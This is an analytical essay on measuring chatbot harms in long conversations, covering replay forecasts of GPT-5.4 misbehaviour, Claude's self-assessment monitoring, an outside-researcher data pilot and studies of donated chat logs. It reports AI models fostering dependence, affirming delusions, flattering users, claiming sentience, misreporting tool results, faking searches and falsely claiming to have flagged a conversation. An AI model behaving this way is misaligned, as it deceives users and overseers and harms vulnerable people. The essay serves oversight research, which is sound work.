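Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. They registered their forecasts before the release, then improved the replay software and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across the models studied. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that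 would mean forecasting 15 or about 7.

The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
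| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay's forecast of a threefold rise in the rate of misreported tool results was impressive, but its forecasts for the categories most relevant to long use were poorer. Encouragement of emotional dependence became two and a half times as common, while the replay forecast a rate slightly below that of the previous model, GPT-5.2. Chance is unlikely to explain the error, because the researchers replayed about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations. In a sample of that size, the forecast represents about 21 cases, whereas the actual rate would have produced about 64.

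Part of the error came from the replay software, which generated replies slightly differently from the live product. To separate this error from the effect of changing conversations, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. They concluded that with perfect software, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The software must therefore have caused part of the threefold error for emotional dependence, and OpenAI says it has since addressed the problem.

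Replay did clearly better than OpenAI's usual hard tests. Among types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the hard tests. But it did not do better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as its predecessor. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change, and an assumption of no change is bound to do poorly on those that did.

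The audit for new misbehaviour is harder to judge, since the only new problem in the period was the browser trick in the last row of the table. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues say their audit would have found it before release. They established this afterwards, and one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence of how well the audit detects others. None of the 20 categories is specifically for sycophancy, although those for dependence and delusions overlap with it. OpenAI may test for sycophancy separately, as it promised in 2025.

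OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The dangerous diet advice in the earlier example is rarer than that, at one case in 200,000 conversations, because most conversations contain several messages.

Outsiders can also use replay. When Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An independent group could still use this method to compare models from different companies, at least roughly, but WildChat's conversations are too short to test long use.

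### Where a new model would have led the conversation

Replay regenerates a single reply, and the user's messages still respond to the old model.

Suppose a man mentions in his third message that his neighbour seems to be watching him. The old model replies that the neighbour may just be looking out of the window, and the man goes on to ask about fixing a fence. In the replay, the new model answers the third message with "That does sound unsettling. Trust your instincts." The grader accepts this reply as sympathetic. The new model then receives the man's original twentieth message, which is about fence posts, and answers it well.

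If the man had been talking to the new model, its reply to his third message might have encouraged him to describe a parked van, then a noise on the phone line. By message 40, the model might have been helping him write an accusation to the police. Replay can't reveal this failure because that conversation never happened with the old model.

A simple calculation shows how large the error could be. Assume that a conversation starts out calm and can turn suspicious, after which it stays that way. The old model turns a calm conversation suspicious with 0.2% of its replies, and the new model with 1%. Both then behave identically, giving a harmful reply 0.1% of the time in a calm conversation and 5% of the time in a suspicious one. If e is the chance that a reply turns the conversation, the share of conversations that are suspicious after n replies is

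s = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The next reply is harmful with probability 5% × s + 0.1% × (1 − s). In a replay, s depends on the old model's e because the old model wrote the earlier replies.

| Earlier replies in the conversation | Forecast from replay | New model's true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.20% | 0.57% |
| 50 | 0.57% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 3.2% |

The forecast is exactly right for the first reply, but after 50 replies it is less than a third of the actual rate. It also matches the old model's rate in every row, so the company would conclude that nothing had changed.

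Replay could still detect the difference if the graders looked for its cause, which in this example is replies that encourage suspicion. The new model gives such replies five times as often as the old one, and about 1,500 replayed replies from each model would be enough to show it. The graders would need to flag "Trust your instincts" as slightly encouraging suspicion, though the reply looks harmless by itself. That is harder than spotting a dangerous instruction, and a rubric this sensitive would also flag a lot of ordinary sympathy.

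Replay can also err in the opposite direction. If the old model made a conversation worse, the new model has to continue from a problem it might not have caused.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture how users and a model adapt to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. This is some evidence that the problem is small for average rates over all traffic, but it's weaker evidence about long conversations, because the study doesn't report forecast errors by conversation length and a simulated user may not grow suspicious the way a real one does. Breaking down the existing forecasts by turn number would be more informative. If forecasts were much worse for turn 100 than for turn 5, the example above would be realistic.

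The replay also covers one conversation at a time. It would give the new model the man's question about his sleeping tablets without Monday's conversation, unless it also restored what the product had stored about him. Williams and colleagues don't discuss memory. Restoring a stored memory profile would be awkward because it is mostly personal details, and de-identification would remove some of the details that might change the reply.

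### Checking each conversation as it happens

After a release, a company can find failures sooner by checking conversations as they happen. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude do this itself through a system called self-assessment. According to Business Today's report on Anthropic's announcement, Claude writes a short assessment immediately after replying. The assessment records whether the conversation involves potentially harmful activity, and can add the reason, the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused. Users don't see it. The system covers a large part of Claude's traffic and every model since Claude Fable 5.

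On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The reported false-positive rate was 1%. The first two figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they aren't true recall. If the classifier caught 90% of harmful conversations and self-assessment caught none that it missed, self-assessment's true recall would be about 70%.

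As with OpenAI's crisis classifiers, false flags could outnumber correct ones. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, self-assessment would flag 780 of them and 9,990 harmless ones.

Those false flags affect privacy. Anthropic says that self-assessment collects no extra data, since Claude has already processed the conversations, but the company may keep flagged conversations for investigation. In this example, it could keep almost 13 harmless conversations for every harmful one. People who write a lot would be the most exposed, because they would accumulate more false flags. Someone may read these individual transcripts, whereas a Clio research run produces clusters.

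Self-assessment flags conversations for later review but does not block them, and Anthropic relies on separate safeguards to stop harmful replies in real time. Anthropic also acknowledges that the system can miss harmful activity, especially when people try to get around it.

The timing of the check is promising for catching long-interaction failures. Claude has just processed the whole conversation, so the fainting at turn 8 is still available to it when it assesses the starvation plan at turn 108. But the system targets misuse, and a user who harms herself by following Claude's advice isn't misusing anything. The record of whether Claude refused is useful when a user asks for something dangerous, but it doesn't help detect flattery about a pension plan, where there was no request to refuse.

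Anthropic has a separate classifier that scans active Claude.ai conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and detects when someone might benefit from further help. Neither system, as described, checks whether Claude's own advice has become worse during the conversation. Anthropic could add that check to the self-assessment, though a model that has agreed with a user's delusion for fifty replies may be a poor judge of its own advice.

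### Failures that take weeks to appear

Fast checks help only once there is a failure to find. OpenAI took three days to recognise GPT-4o's sycophancy, even though anyone could notice it in one reply. The replay study took much longer to reveal the increase in replies that encouraged emotional dependence. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's traffic from one to three weeks after release but first looked at the results on 21 April, more than six weeks after release. They waited deliberately so that the results couldn't influence their forecasts, and other OpenAI staff may have been tracking the same rate. Still, the study's design shows how long careful measurement can take.

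A failure that takes six weeks of use to develop can't appear in real conversations until six weeks after release, however good the classifier. Privacy rules can make it harder to trace by then. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days would have lost the first twelve days of each early user's history, which might include the reply that started the problem.

A slower release would limit the harm. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users develops a serious problem after six weeks. If 500 million people receive the new model at once, 50,000 of them are affected before the company can know. If 1% receive it first, 500 are affected, which is still enough to detect the problem. But everyone else would wait six weeks for the new model and any safety improvements it includes.

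Companies currently replace models in less time than some problems may take to develop. In Williams and colleagues' data, conversations with GPT-5.1 begin on 12 November 2025 and those with GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days later. A user who started on the first date, switched models on the second and developed a problem after six weeks would have spent about four weeks with GPT-5.1 and two with GPT-5.2. An analyst who then found the problem could easily blame the wrong model.

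## Outside researchers given access to Claude usage data

Only the company's staff could work out which model had caused that user's problem, since nobody else has the conversations. The company also writes the classifiers and decides which results to publish. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Stanford computer scientist Anka Reuel on the usage reports that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

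Outside researchers with access to the data could easily fill some of the gaps in those reports. Anthropic searched 1.5 million conversations for disempowering patterns but published no rates by conversation length, and OpenAI announced large falls in undesired replies without giving the starting rates. Researchers could calculate both, and could also test whether the results hold up under a different rubric.

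In *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, urged AI companies to pilot larger programmes for sharing usage data with researchers. Anthropic ran a pilot in 2026 and believes it was the first time outsiders had carried out independent public studies on an AI company's own usage data. In OpenAI's earlier collaboration with MIT, only OpenAI's staff analysed production traffic.

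### How the pilot worked

The three teams were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic picked groups it already knew that had expertise it lacked. The work began in February. Each team chose its own research questions and wrote its own facets, which are the questions that Claude answers about every conversation in Clio. Anthropic's staff helped phrase the facets so that Clio could run them, and its legal and privacy teams checked the final versions.

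Clio ran each team's facets on a separate random sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford and Oxford samples came from Claude.ai, and METR's came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. All the users had Free, Pro or Max accounts, so the pilot excluded business customers and apps that other developers build on Claude.

The researchers received tallies for multiple-choice and numerical facets, and the names, descriptions and sizes of clusters for open-ended ones, but never saw a conversation. Before sharing the clusters, Anthropic's staff read all of them and edited or removed those that described how users had got round its safeguards. This affected between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study, covering 3–4% of the conversations. Some of the missing clusters could matter for long use, since users can get round a safeguard by pressing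 for many turns.

Anthropic also published the outputs the teams received. These total 2,077 rows, according to *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, which sells privacy-compliance services.

The agreements let Anthropic review the teams' work for users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It couldn't block a finding for being embarrassing. The teams had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first draft. Anthropic asked for some corrections to their descriptions of how Clio works.

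Anthropic's right to review findings for accuracy could give it more influence than it seems to. If a team had found that Claude's advice got worse after turn 50, Anthropic would have had to let them publish, but it could have questioned whether their facet measured bad advice. The researchers couldn't have read the transcripts to defend it.

### The Stanford study and long conversations

None of the three studies looked for long-interaction failures, followed users across conversations or examined memory. The Stanford study comes closest, because its data include the number of turns and cover health and personal problems as well as work.

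Shao and colleagues asked what work people bring to Claude, how much control they keep and where the collaboration goes wrong. They applied 17 facets, 15 of which they wrote, to 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May. Clio returned 891 clusters, with tables showing how answers to the different facets were related.

The paper's headline result is that 56% of tasks were "consequential" or "high-stakes", meaning that they affected other people, were hard to undo or could do serious damage. This excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task to rate, so the share of all conversations is about 37%. Anthropic's post nevertheless reported that "over half of Claude conversations" involved people delegating consequential tasks. The paper makes a similar error when it says that Claude actively taught the user in 67% of conversations. That figure covers only the 175,000 conversations in which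 the user was trying to learn something, and the share of all conversations is 47%. Outsiders can catch such errors only when a study publishes its counts, as this one did.

Several of the Stanford measures would miss the failures that matter in long personal use, or count them as successes. One example is the case of the woman who received the starvation plan.

- **Stakes.** Claude rated each task on whether it could be undone, how many people would see the result and how much damage a mistake would do. The instructions' examples of high-stakes work are regulatory filings, contracts and software that thousands of people use. A meal plan is private and affects only the person who asked for it, so Claude might put it in the lowest category. Personal health and lifestyle guidance scored 1.19 out of 3 on average, against 2.14 for legal and financial guidance.
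- **Friction.** Shao and colleagues define this as anything that slows the user's progress towards their goal, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. If Claude had refused to write the starvation plan, the refusal would have counted as friction. Writing it would not.
- **Control.** In 72% of conversations the human led and Claude assisted. The woman's would probably be one of them, since she decided what she wanted and asked for it.

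These measures suit the study's purpose of understanding work, but the 72% isn't evidence that people are safe from a chatbot's influence. Someone can direct a whole conversation and still come away with a false belief that the chatbot confirmed.

The results on arguing with Claude are harder to interpret. Among conversations with friction in which users challenged Claude's reasoning, 81.5% ended productively, meaning the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning. In Anthropic's own study of personal advice, Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back. Both results could be true, because pushback usually helps when Claude has written a wrong line of code but may only make it give in when it has fairly assessed someone's girlfriend. But a classifier that judges productivity by the user's goal could also count Claude giving in as a good outcome. Nobody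 outside Anthropic can read the conversations to find out how often that happened.

One cluster, directly relevant to safety, contains users who met a refusal and tried to get past it with urgency, emotional appeals, social pressure or claims of authority. Shao and colleagues class this as an "active" way of recovering from friction, alongside supplying a missing file or asking a clarifying question, so it counts toward their finding that users took active steps in 78.7% of conversations with friction. Safety researchers would want to know how often the pressure worked and after how many turns. The published tables might show whether these conversations were longer than others, but not the turn at which Claude gave way.

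Shao and colleagues suggest that friction is more common when the stakes are higher, but conversation length could also explain part of this result. High-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns and the most trivial ones 6.5, so friction had nearly twice as many chances to occur in the high-stakes ones.

These data contain almost no information about repeated use. Users restarted the conversation in only 0.8% of cases with friction, but this counts only restarts within the same chat and, as Shao and colleagues point out, misses anyone who gave up and opened a new one. The man who asked about his sleeping tablets would count as two unrelated people.

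### What the Stanford team couldn't check

Shao and colleagues say they couldn't check their labels against the Claude.ai conversations or examine how individual conversations unfolded, and they expect a few labels to be wrong. This left them with two interpretations of one result. As tasks went from consequential to high-stakes, the share of conversations in which users mainly reworked Claude's output fell from 60% to 52%, and the share in which they mainly tried to understand it rose from 11% to 21%. In one part of the paper, they take this to mean that people scrutinise Claude's work more closely when a lot depends on it. In the conclusion, they say it might mean that human oversight weakens where it matters most. Reading fifty of the conversations would probably settle the question.

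Their tests of the facets were also too small to rule out frequent errors. They tuned the wording on only ten WildChat conversations. Even if ten new conversations were all rated correctly, the error rate could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 new conversations, all rated correctly.

They then ran the facets on 10,000 more WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers were spread over the available categories. For K categories with shares p₁ to p_K, the measure is

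H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

The score is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread equally across the categories. Four of the facets scored between 0.75 and 0.80, so Claude wasn't giving one answer to everything. The score doesn't measure whether the answers were right, since a classifier that picked categories at random would score about 1.

A team studying long use could test its facets without seeing private data. It could first run them on a hundred long conversations it had written with failures at known turns, and on another hundred without any. Simulated users differ from real ones, so Anthropic's staff could also rate some of the long conversations that users share through the feedback button, and tell the team only how often its facets agreed with the staff's ratings.

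The samples are large enough to study some safety questions. Sharma and colleagues measured severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 190 such conversations. An outside team could write its own definition and check whether it finds a similar rate.

### Feelings at Oxford, working time at METR

The other two teams hadn't finished their write-ups when Anthropic announced the pilot's early results in August, so Anthropic's post is the main account of their work.

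The Oxford team studied how people feel while using Claude and how those feelings relate to its behaviour. When Claude was warm, users tended to be more positive. When it refused or disagreed, they tended to push back, and when it was eccentric, they engaged more intellectually. States such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment also occurred together in much the same patterns as in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

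The early results are relevant to personal use, but they don't show whether cheerful users draw out warmer replies or warmer replies cheer users up. Claude also judged both the user's mood and the reply's warmth from the same transcript, which could create a link by itself, as in Anthropic's disempowerment study. The thumbs-up ratings in that study showed that a happy user isn't necessarily safe.

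To study long use, the Oxford team would need to know the order of events within each conversation. It could ask Claude to rate the user's mood and its own warmth separately for the first and last ten messages, then compare conversations where Claude started warm with those where it became warm later. Anthropic removed one of the team's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading clusters, so this more complicated question would need careful testing.

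METR wanted to know how much time coding agents save and whether newer models save more. In February, METR (2026) reported that its experiment had stopped giving a reliable answer, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. Usage data avoid that problem. METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI and compared that with how long the task actually took. The sample covered the periods before and after a model release.

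Early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time. METR also compared Claude's estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. The correlation supports using the estimates to rank tasks by length, but not to measure the size of the saving, because estimates that were all double the true times would correlate just as well. The study provides little evidence about safety in long conversations, but a similar design could be useful for comparing unsafe replies in long conversations before and after a release.

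### Who decides what outsiders may publish

The researchers chose the questions and drew the conclusions, while Anthropic chose the researchers, paid for the runs, operated the system and read every output first. Captain Compliance calls this a "meaningful but bounded form of independence", which seems fair. The agreements explicitly allow the teams to publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. But none of the teams asked how often Claude harms its users, so the pilot hasn't tested how Anthropic would use its review rights on a finding that could seriously damage the company.

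Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Experts were also concerned that the companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic then gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. It can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Customer data remain off limits, so even this much closer access wouldn't help anyone study long conversations.

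In November, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic is developing its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought the company had made the right decision.

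Anthropic withheld far less in the pilot, and information about users' habits is less useful to a rival than information about how to train a model. But confidential information is one of Anthropic's four grounds for review. A table showing that one version of Claude handles long conversations about suicide worse than another would be valuable to the public but commercially sensitive. Before that kind of study, Anthropic and the researchers would need to agree that failure rates aren't confidential.

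### What Anthropic learned

Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive. The partnerships began in February and the first results appeared in August, about three months after the last conversations in Stanford's sample. A company could replace a model in that time, so a safety finding might arrive too late to protect the model's users.

Developing the questions was the main practical problem. Anthropic's own researchers revise theirs over weeks, looking at new results each time. Outside teams couldn't do this because every dataset needed a privacy review before Anthropic could share it. They practised on WildChat instead, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude conversations. The mismatch would be worse for long use, since WildChat contains few long conversations. Anthropic is looking for ways to let outsiders develop their questions more fully beforehand.

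Conversations that change subject are also difficult to analyze because Clio assigns each conversation to only one cluster per open-ended facet. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, and long ones are probably overrepresented among them.

METR's proposal overlapped with Anthropic's own study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, which Anthropic published separately. Anthropic welcomed the overlap, put METR in touch with its economists, and says that both teams' work improved. Such contact helps researchers avoid misunderstanding the data, but it also makes their results a little less independent, because teams that agree on a method will share its flaws.

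Before expanding the programme, Anthropic wants to decide what kinds of studies it can support and how many it can run at once, and it has invited interested researchers to fill in a form. It is starting slowly to protect privacy, safety and the quality of the research. Following users over time would need a new privacy analysis, because the current one relies on each study having its own random sample and time window. Microsoft has shown that a provider can do longitudinal work and publish only group figures. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, a study of Bing Copilot, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had access to Microsoft's data. They removed identifying details automatically, worked from files of classifier outputs and reported only averages and counts covering more than 200 users. Anthropic could let outside teams write the questions for a similar study.

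### Working without a provider

Researchers without a partnership can rebuild Clio from its published description, as *CLIOPATRA* and *Urania* did, or use open-source versions that programmers have released. Anyone can run these on public chats and then read the transcripts in a cluster, which the pilot's teams couldn't do with Claude conversations. Public data is therefore better for measuring how often Clio's summaries miss something that happened late in a conversation.

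WildChat's conversations lean towards casual and creative use, and Shao and colleagues note that its users aren't representative. Reuel's project, the AI Observatory, covers a wider range by combining seven existing datasets of conversations with several chatbots, all collected with the users' consent. But people who agree to share their chats may leave out the ones about their marriage or health.

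Public collections are also poor evidence about repeated use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, describes WildChat's conversations as single sessions from anonymous users, so researchers can read full chats but can't track the same user across them.

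## Chat histories donated by users

Users can give researchers their own chat histories. ChatGPT's export file contains a user's conversations, with dates and the name of the model. Researchers can also ask donors what happened afterwards, which a transcript seldom shows. But people often donate because something went wrong, so their records are much better evidence of how a failure develops than of how often it happens.

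### Nineteen people harmed by a chatbot

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed the chats of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose relatives said so. Some responded to a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI. The website of SPIRALS, the Stanford project behind the study, includes the question "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

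The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half of the conversations had no more than about 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. The eleven logs with dates cover between 346 and 1,006 days. One person exchanged 121,415 messages with a chatbot in 984 conversations over 583 days. A random sample of 0.5% of conversations, the rate in the newspapers' lawsuit against OpenAI, would include about five of those 984, and nothing would link them to each other.

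Ten of the eleven people with dated logs had their longest conversation in the first half of their history and then had dozens or hundreds more. A study of very long conversations would miss those later ones.

The records also show how people's use changed. One participant first asked for career advice, came to rely on the chatbot to think through spiritual life and romance, and finally planned a wedding with a character it was playing. Another fell in love with a character while writing a screenplay. In a companion study, *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), nine interviewees described similar experiences, which often began with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support or role-play. Clio would probably put the career advice and the wedding in different clusters, which wouldn't show that the same person had gone from one to the other.

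Some participants wrote ritual greetings and coded messages to carry the chatbot's personality into new conversations and check that it was still "their" chatbot. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar practice, but single transcripts couldn't show how often any one person did it.

The researchers also know more about what happened outside the chats. Journalists had investigated some of the cases and confirmed the events. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

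### Twenty-eight codes, checked by hand

The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples from the logs and drew up 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviors, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each code, using the three previous messages as context. A message usually counted as a match if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for codes about harm.

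To check the model, the researchers took ten flagged messages and ten random ones for each code, 560 in all. Three people rated each message without seeing the model's answer. The model matched their majority view 77.9% of the time. After allowing for chance, its agreement with them (0.57) was close to their agreement with each other (0.61).

Those figures don't show that the model tends to flag too many messages. Of the 280 random messages, it flagged 49, while the human majority flagged 25. The table shows how this over-flagging varies by code. Its rates are shares of the chatbot's messages, or of the user's messages in the last row, averaged over the 19 people.

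| Code | Published rate | Flagged messages that raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

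The figure for sentience looks sound, but the one for grand significance looks too high. If only 4 in 13 flags are right, the true rate is nearer 12%. Thirteen messages are too few to settle this, and the human raters weren't unanimous about any of the four they confirmed. Moore and colleagues also report in one part of the paper that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in another that more than 80% were. Either rate would be high, but both depend partly on codes with many false flags.

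Averaging over people stops the heaviest users from dominating the results, but it also hides how unevenly some behaviour is spread. The model flagged 45,086 chatbot messages for romantic interest. If chatbots wrote half of all the messages, that is about 23% of their messages, while the published average across people is 9.1%. A few heavy users must therefore account for many of the flagged messages.

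Two researchers read every user message that the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicide or self-harm and 82 of 133 for violence. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9% (about seven cases). After the violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. The paper gives the rate of encouraging violence as 33.3% in one passage and 17% in another.

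These results show that dangerous replies happened, but the percentages are uncertain. The researchers don't report reading every flagged reply the way they did the users' messages, and in the smaller check the raters confirmed only 3 of 10 replies flagged for encouraging self-harm and 3 of 10 flagged for encouraging violence. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that Moore called these conversations "edge cases" within the group.

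### Long conversations and romantic messages

Moore and colleagues also asked whether some kinds of message go with longer conversations. For each code, they fitted this equation to the messages:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

The ratio e^β₁ is the number of messages remaining after a coded message divided by the number remaining after an uncoded one at the same relative position. It was more than 2 when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 1.5 when the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

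The equation can't show that romantic talk keeps people chatting. If a conversation has N messages and a fraction f of them have passed, N × (1 − f) remain. Message 10 of 20 and message 500 of 1,000 are both halfway through, but the second has 50 times as many messages after it because its conversation is longer. The ratio therefore mainly measures whether romantic messages are more common in long conversations.

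This might be because romantic replies keep people talking, or because people who are already attached stay in one conversation for fear of losing "their" chatbot in a new one. A few participants might also happen to write both long conversations and romantic ones. The researchers accounted for differences between participants when they calculated the uncertainty, but not in the estimate itself.

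They suggest that safeguards may weaken over many turns. Their data could be used to test this by comparing how often the chatbot claims to be sentient in the first 50 and last 50 replies of the same conversation, or in one person's first and twelfth months.

After a romantic message, the odds that the chatbot would express romantic interest within the next three messages were 7.4 times the baseline, and the odds that it would claim to be sentient were 3.9 times the baseline. The probabilities increased by smaller factors than the odds. If the baseline probability were 30%, multiplying the odds by 7.4 would raise it to 76%, about two and a half times as high. The baseline also includes conversations about physics and inventions, where romance is unlikely, so some of the difference comes from the subject of the conversation rather than the romantic message.

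A classifier may not use the whole record even when it is available. Gemini read only four messages at a time, so for the woman who had been skipping meals, it would classify the meal plan at turn 108 without the mention of fainting at turn 8. It would also classify the man's question about sleeping tablets without Monday's conversation. A person reading the log could connect the messages in each case.

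The analysis could also miss the effects of memory, because the researchers omitted messages that ChatGPT hides from the user. These messages usually contain instructions or context and can influence the reply. If one of them contained the note about the cook who dislikes negativity, the pension advice would look like ordinary flattery.

### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old with no history of mental illness, came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had made a mathematical discovery. Fortune (2025) reports that he became paranoid over about three weeks and gave up the belief with help from Google's Gemini. Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the full transcript from Brooks. It is longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional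 spirals*.

Adler ran a sample of 200 messages through classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had published with their work on emotional use of ChatGPT. Futurism reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. If Adler drew the sample at random, the first figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

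The result suggests that OpenAI already had tools that could have picked out this conversation. A high rate of flags over hundreds of messages is also a more reliable signal than a single flag, which is likely to occur by accident in any long chat. If a classifier wrongly flagged 30% of harmless messages and its errors were independent, it would almost never flag 80% of a 200-message sample from a harmless conversation. In practice the errors would be correlated, since a chatbot might give praise in nearly every reply during an enthusiastic but harmless session about someone's novel. Adler's analysis doesn't include ordinary long conversations for comparison, so it can't show how many of them the same rule would flag.

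OpenAI had finished withdrawing its overly agreeable GPT-4o update by the end of April, so the update can't explain all of what happened to Brooks in May.

Adler also read the transcript and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Brooks might reasonably have believed that somebody at the company was looking into it. Classifiers for agreement would miss these false claims.

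Adler chose this single case because it had gone badly wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often such conversations happen. It may also overlap with the Stanford study's sample, which includes people whose stories the press had already covered.

### Adding a real history to a test

A donated log can't show how the chatbot would have responded without the user's history. If a chatbot becomes more flattering over a year, the cause might be its stored notes, a new model or a change in the user's life. Jain and colleagues separated the effect of the history by asking models the same questions with and without it.

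In one study, 38 students chatted with GPT 4.1 Mini on the study's website instead of donating their ChatGPT logs. Each produced about 34,000 tokens of conversation on average. The students could delete anything they wanted to keep out of the study, but only six did, removing 14 queries in total. They may also have avoided sensitive subjects.

The test used ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the person was at fault in any way. GPT-4o judged the answers and matched the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of 300 answers. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

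| Model | Sycophantic with no history | Change with raw conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

With a memory profile, Gemini's sycophancy rate went from 30% to roughly 75%. The researchers also gave the models unrelated conversations of the same length that contained no information about the student. Sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Most of the effect of the raw conversations on these three models may therefore come from the amount of text before the question. If so, a chatbot could become more agreeable late in a conversation even if it had learned nothing about the user.

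The memory profiles condense the conversations, so length can't explain their effect. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. They could check this by giving the model the same instruction with another student's profile. The result for Llama is less certain because 38% of the students' histories made it write nonsense, and the researchers had to drop them.

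The researchers also tested whether explanations of political topics leaned towards the student's views. Access to the chat history alone made no significant difference. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views on a four-point scale. Flattery and political mirroring may therefore need separate tests.

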